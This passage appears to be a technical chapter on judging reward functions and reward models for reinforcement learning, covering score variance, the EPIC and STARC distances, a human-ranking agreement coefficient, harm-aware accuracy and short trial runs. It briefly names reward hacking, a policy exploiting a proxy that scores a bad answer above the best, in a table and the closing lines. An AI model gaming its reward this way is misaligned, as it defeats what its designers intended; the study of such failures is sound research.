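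Accuracy also ignores how far apart the scores are, so a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still give almost equal scores to all the answers that the policy is likely to write. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that this slows policy-gradient training. The time needed to raise the reward by a given amount is at least proportional to v^(−1/3), where v is the variance of the proxy's scores over the starting policy's answers to a prompt, averaged over prompts. Dividing v by 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long.

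To test this, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model on several proxies, using another reward model as the true reward. One proxy ranked answers exactly as the true reward did, but its scores were squeezed closer together. The true reward rose more slowly with this proxy than with proxies that ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own answers correctly. After one pass through the data, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance of the proxy's scores and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These figures come from only a few rewards, and the squeezed proxy lowers the correlation for accuracy. Accuracy also matters more as training goes on, because the true reward levels off sooner with an inaccurate proxy and may then fall.

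The same reward model can give widely different scores to one policy's answers and similar scores to another's. When Razin and colleagues trained various language models with four public reward models, the best reward model depended on the starting policy. One of the four produced the highest score variance every time and the largest gain in its own score, but it was too inaccurate to improve the true reward.

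Which reward model is best also depends on the algorithm. If a system only picks the highest-scoring of several answers, the size of the gaps between scores doesn't matter, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. GRPO divides the scores in each group by their standard deviation, so shrinking all the gaps by the same factor would have no effect.

### Distances that ignore shaping and scale

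Two reward functions can look very different and still rank policies identically, for example if they differ only by potential-based shaping or by scale. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC that ignores both differences. Its first step converts each reward to a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γ R(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γ R(S, A, S′) ]

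Here S, S′ and A are random states and actions from distributions that the designer chooses. Shaping subtracts Φ(s) from every reward for leaving s, so it also lowers the average of those rewards by Φ(s), and subtracting that average cancels the change. The first term in the bracket cancels γΦ(s′) in the same way, and the last term removes any constant.

The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a sample of transitions, and the distance is

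D = √( (1 − ρ) / 2 )

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

Gleave and colleagues proved that the regret of the proxy's best policy is at most 16 K ‖R‖ D / (1 − γ), where ‖R‖ is the size of the true reward and D is the distance between the proxy and the true reward. K must be large enough that, at every time step, no transition's share under the best policy for either reward exceeds K times its share of the sample. With γ = 0.99 and both K and ‖R‖ equal to 1, a distance of 0.01 gives a bound of 16. If the sample leaves out a transition that the proxy's best policy uses, no K is large enough and the bound does not apply.

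They then trained agents to move around a wall to a goal, using the true reward, four learned rewards and a deliberately misleading one called Mirage. Mirage matches the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the goal. The table gives each reward's distance from the true one, multiplied by 1,000, for three samples of transitions.

| Training reward | Random moves | Expert moves | Both | True return after training |
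|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | −5.2 |
| Learned from reward labels | 35.8 | 33.7 | 26.1 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 68.7 | 100 | 56.8 | −5.6 |
| Learned from demonstrations (states) | 572 | 520 | 404 | −27.3 |
| Learned from demonstrations (states and actions) | 776 | 930 | 894 | −30.7 |
| Mirage | 17.0 | 0.05 | 397 | −30.4 |

Among the learned rewards, a small distance from the true reward went with a good return, even after the team moved the wall. On expert moves, however, Mirage was indistinguishable from the true reward. Only the mixed sample revealed the difference, because in its episodes the agent often got past the wall and then strayed from the goal.

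For the two rewards learned from demonstrations, the return also depended heavily on the learner. The policies trained alongside those rewards had returns of −5.4 and −5.1. New agents trained from scratch on the same rewards did far worse, presumably because they reached places where the rewards were wrong.

The standard form draws S and S′ independently, so many of the transitions in the formula are impossible, such as a jump from one side of the maze to the other. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward may be inaccurate on these transitions because its training data contained nothing similar.

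STARC, the family of distances that Skalse and colleagues proposed, uses the environment's real transitions. One version replaces each reward with

c(R)(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γ V(S′) ]

where S′ is the state that the action actually leads to, and V is the value under some fixed policy, such as random moves. The method then divides each result by its size and measures how far apart the two are. The distance is zero exactly when both rewards put all policies in the same order.

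Suppose the proxy rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁. Skalse and colleagues proved that switching from π₁ to π₂ lowers the true return, measured as a fraction of its possible range, by at most a constant times the STARC distance between the proxy and the true reward. They also proved that some such switch lowers it by at least another constant times that distance. A small STARC distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for low worst-case regret. EPIC gives neither guarantee in this form. The proofs assume finitely many states and actions.

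Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.86 for a STARC distance and 0.78 for EPIC. The regret was calculated from the best policies for each reward, so it did not depend on learning. In a continuous task with a robot arm, the distance between the true reward and a shaped copy should have been 0, but the estimate from samples was 0.90. The estimate for a reward with every sign reversed was 1.71, so the estimates were in the right order but hard to interpret.

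A distance of this kind doesn't show whether an agent will learn. On the 8×8 Door Key grid, the sparse reward is at distance zero from itself, yet PPO rarely succeeded with it. Training with hand-written bonuses solved the task, even though the bonuses changed the ranking of policies and so put the reward at a distance above zero from the sparse one.

### Agreement with a person's ranking

EPIC and STARC both need the true reward, which designers outside benchmarks rarely have. The agreement score that helped practitioners with Hungry Thirsty and Lunar Lander needs only a person's judgement of which episodes are better. Muslimani and colleagues call it the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. If P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward put in the same order, and Q the number they put in opposite orders, it is

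(P − Q) / √( (P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y) )

where X counts pairs that only the reward ties and Y pairs that only the person ties. This is a version of Kendall's τ, so it again runs from −1 to 1.

A self-driving car's reward function might give a return of 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that crashes in one trip out of ten averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, although most people would rather stay parked. The four options (a safe trip, staying parked, a crash and this policy) form six pairs. The reward orders five of them correctly and one incorrectly, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

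This score weights every pair equally, although the one wrong pair could matter more than the other five. If training can't produce a perfect driver, the choice may be between a car that sometimes crashes and one that stays parked.

The episodes also have to be varied enough to reveal a fault. Muslimani and colleagues used episodes from agents partly trained on different rewards. In Hungry Thirsty, scores from 12 episodes agreed closely with scores from 1,200. This suggests that a small set may be enough to catch ordinary mistakes, but it is no evidence about a rare exploit that appears in neither set.

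The researchers judged each reward by training Q-learning and two related algorithms on it under several settings, so the results don't depend on a single learner. But the "expert" ranking in that study came from the true metric, so participants who had the score were using the true metric indirectly. In the Lunar Lander study, a person compared 148 pairs of video clips.

Muslimani and colleagues later turned the coefficient into a loss for training reward models, and it matched or beat the usual loss on three standard tasks. Agreement with the comparisons used in training is not an independent test of a reward model, so the designer needs new comparisons to evaluate it.

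### Reward errors that help

All of these measures treat any departure from the true reward, or from a person's ranking, as a fault. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, argue that some errors do no harm and others speed up learning. They analysed a simplified policy that gives each possible answer y its own adjustable score. Policy-gradient training changes that score at the rate

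π(y) × ( r(y) − V )

where π(y) is the answer's current probability, r(y) its reward and V the policy's average reward. A common answer that is slightly better than average can therefore gain faster than a rare one that is much better.

For example, suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 1%, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and many different bad answers share the remaining 79%, each with a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.62. The best answer's score rises at a rate of 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016 and the mediocre one's at 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.284, about 18 times as fast. The best answer's probability falls at first. Once the policy gives the mediocre answer almost every time, training pushes it only weakly towards the best one.

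Suppose the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1 as well. Only the best answer is then above average, so training moves straight towards it. Shang and colleagues proved that such an error can save an arbitrarily large amount of training time if the best answer starts out rare enough. The proof assumes that there is a single prompt, that gradients are exact, and that raising one answer's score doesn't affect the others.

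Their classification depends on the starting policy as well as the reward:

| Error in the proxy | Usual effect |
|---|---|
| A bad answer scores above the best one | Harmful: reward hacking |
| A common bad answer gets a middling score | Harmful: learning can stall there |
| An answer that isn't the best gets the wrong score, but one below the policy's starting average | Harmless |
| A very rare answer gets the wrong score | Harmless |
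| A common mediocre answer gets a low score | Helpful |

A rare error can be harmless in a short training run but disastrous if training continues for long enough. This is why the fourth row differs from the example in which a harmful action with a 0.1% share ruined the policy. The example assumed that optimisation continued to the end, whereas Shang and colleagues' result covers a limited amount of training. With the example's scores of 1 and 0.9, their equation implies that an action starting at 0.1% takes about 76 times as long to reach 50% as one starting at 10%.

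Shang and colleagues used the classification to adjust ranking accuracy. Their harm-aware version does not count a wrongly ranked pair as an error if the reward model scores the worse answer below the policy's average. If that average is 0.5, scoring the worse answer 0.4 and the better one 0.3 is no longer an error, but scoring them 0.7 and 0.6 still is. They compared the measures by training four language models with each of 13 reward models. The harm-aware version usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving less weight to improbable answers brought no consistent improvement.

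The same theory suggests when partial credit might backfire. Shang and colleagues used GRPO to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model to follow two instructions at once, one of which might be to start the response with a verb. When one instruction was much easier at the start of training, a reward of 0.5 for each could teach the model only the easier one, while rewarding only responses that followed both could teach both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. There were exceptions, including cases where partial credit taught both instructions and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

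### What a trial run adds

The tests need different information, and the evidence that they predict the results of training varies a great deal.

| Test | True reward needed? | Starting policy needed? | Evidence from trained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | Yes, on a sample | Only if the sample comes from it | Poor guide in the Atari example |
| Ranking accuracy | No, preference labels | No | Many reward models, often a weak correlation |
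| EPIC | Yes | No, but a sample of transitions | Six rewards in a maze |
| STARC | Yes | No, but the environment | None, only computed best policies |
| Trajectory agreement | No, a person's ranking | No | Two studies with 11 people each |
| Score variance | No | Yes | A handful of reward models |
| Harm-aware accuracy | No, preference labels | Yes | 13 reward models, correlation below 0.4 |

The check that Luo and colleagues ran on a robot's initial behaviour also needs the starting policy and labels for the failures of interest. Laidlaw and colleagues' correlation needs a base policy and the true reward.

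These tests all leave out the learning process. A short trial run shows whether the agent finds the reward by exploring, whether the critic learns fast enough, and how both affect the chosen algorithm. It can also reveal behaviour that nobody thought to include in a sample, such as walking in circles. On the 8×8 grid, short trials were usually enough to pick a good reward out of three.

Training an agent on a reward function can give misleading evidence about whether the reward is good. Gleave and colleagues note that an agent may fail because of the training algorithm even when the reward is fine. An agent may also succeed with a faulty reward. If a user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the reward ranks them A, C, B, the agent still goes to A. The fault appears only if A later becomes unavailable and the agent chooses C. Comparing the rewards could reveal this fault before any training,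 and a rough EPIC estimate on a simple task took 17 seconds.

A short training run also can't reveal an exploit that takes longer to learn. The designer can reduce this risk by training for longer on the most promising reward and continuing to measure task success separately.
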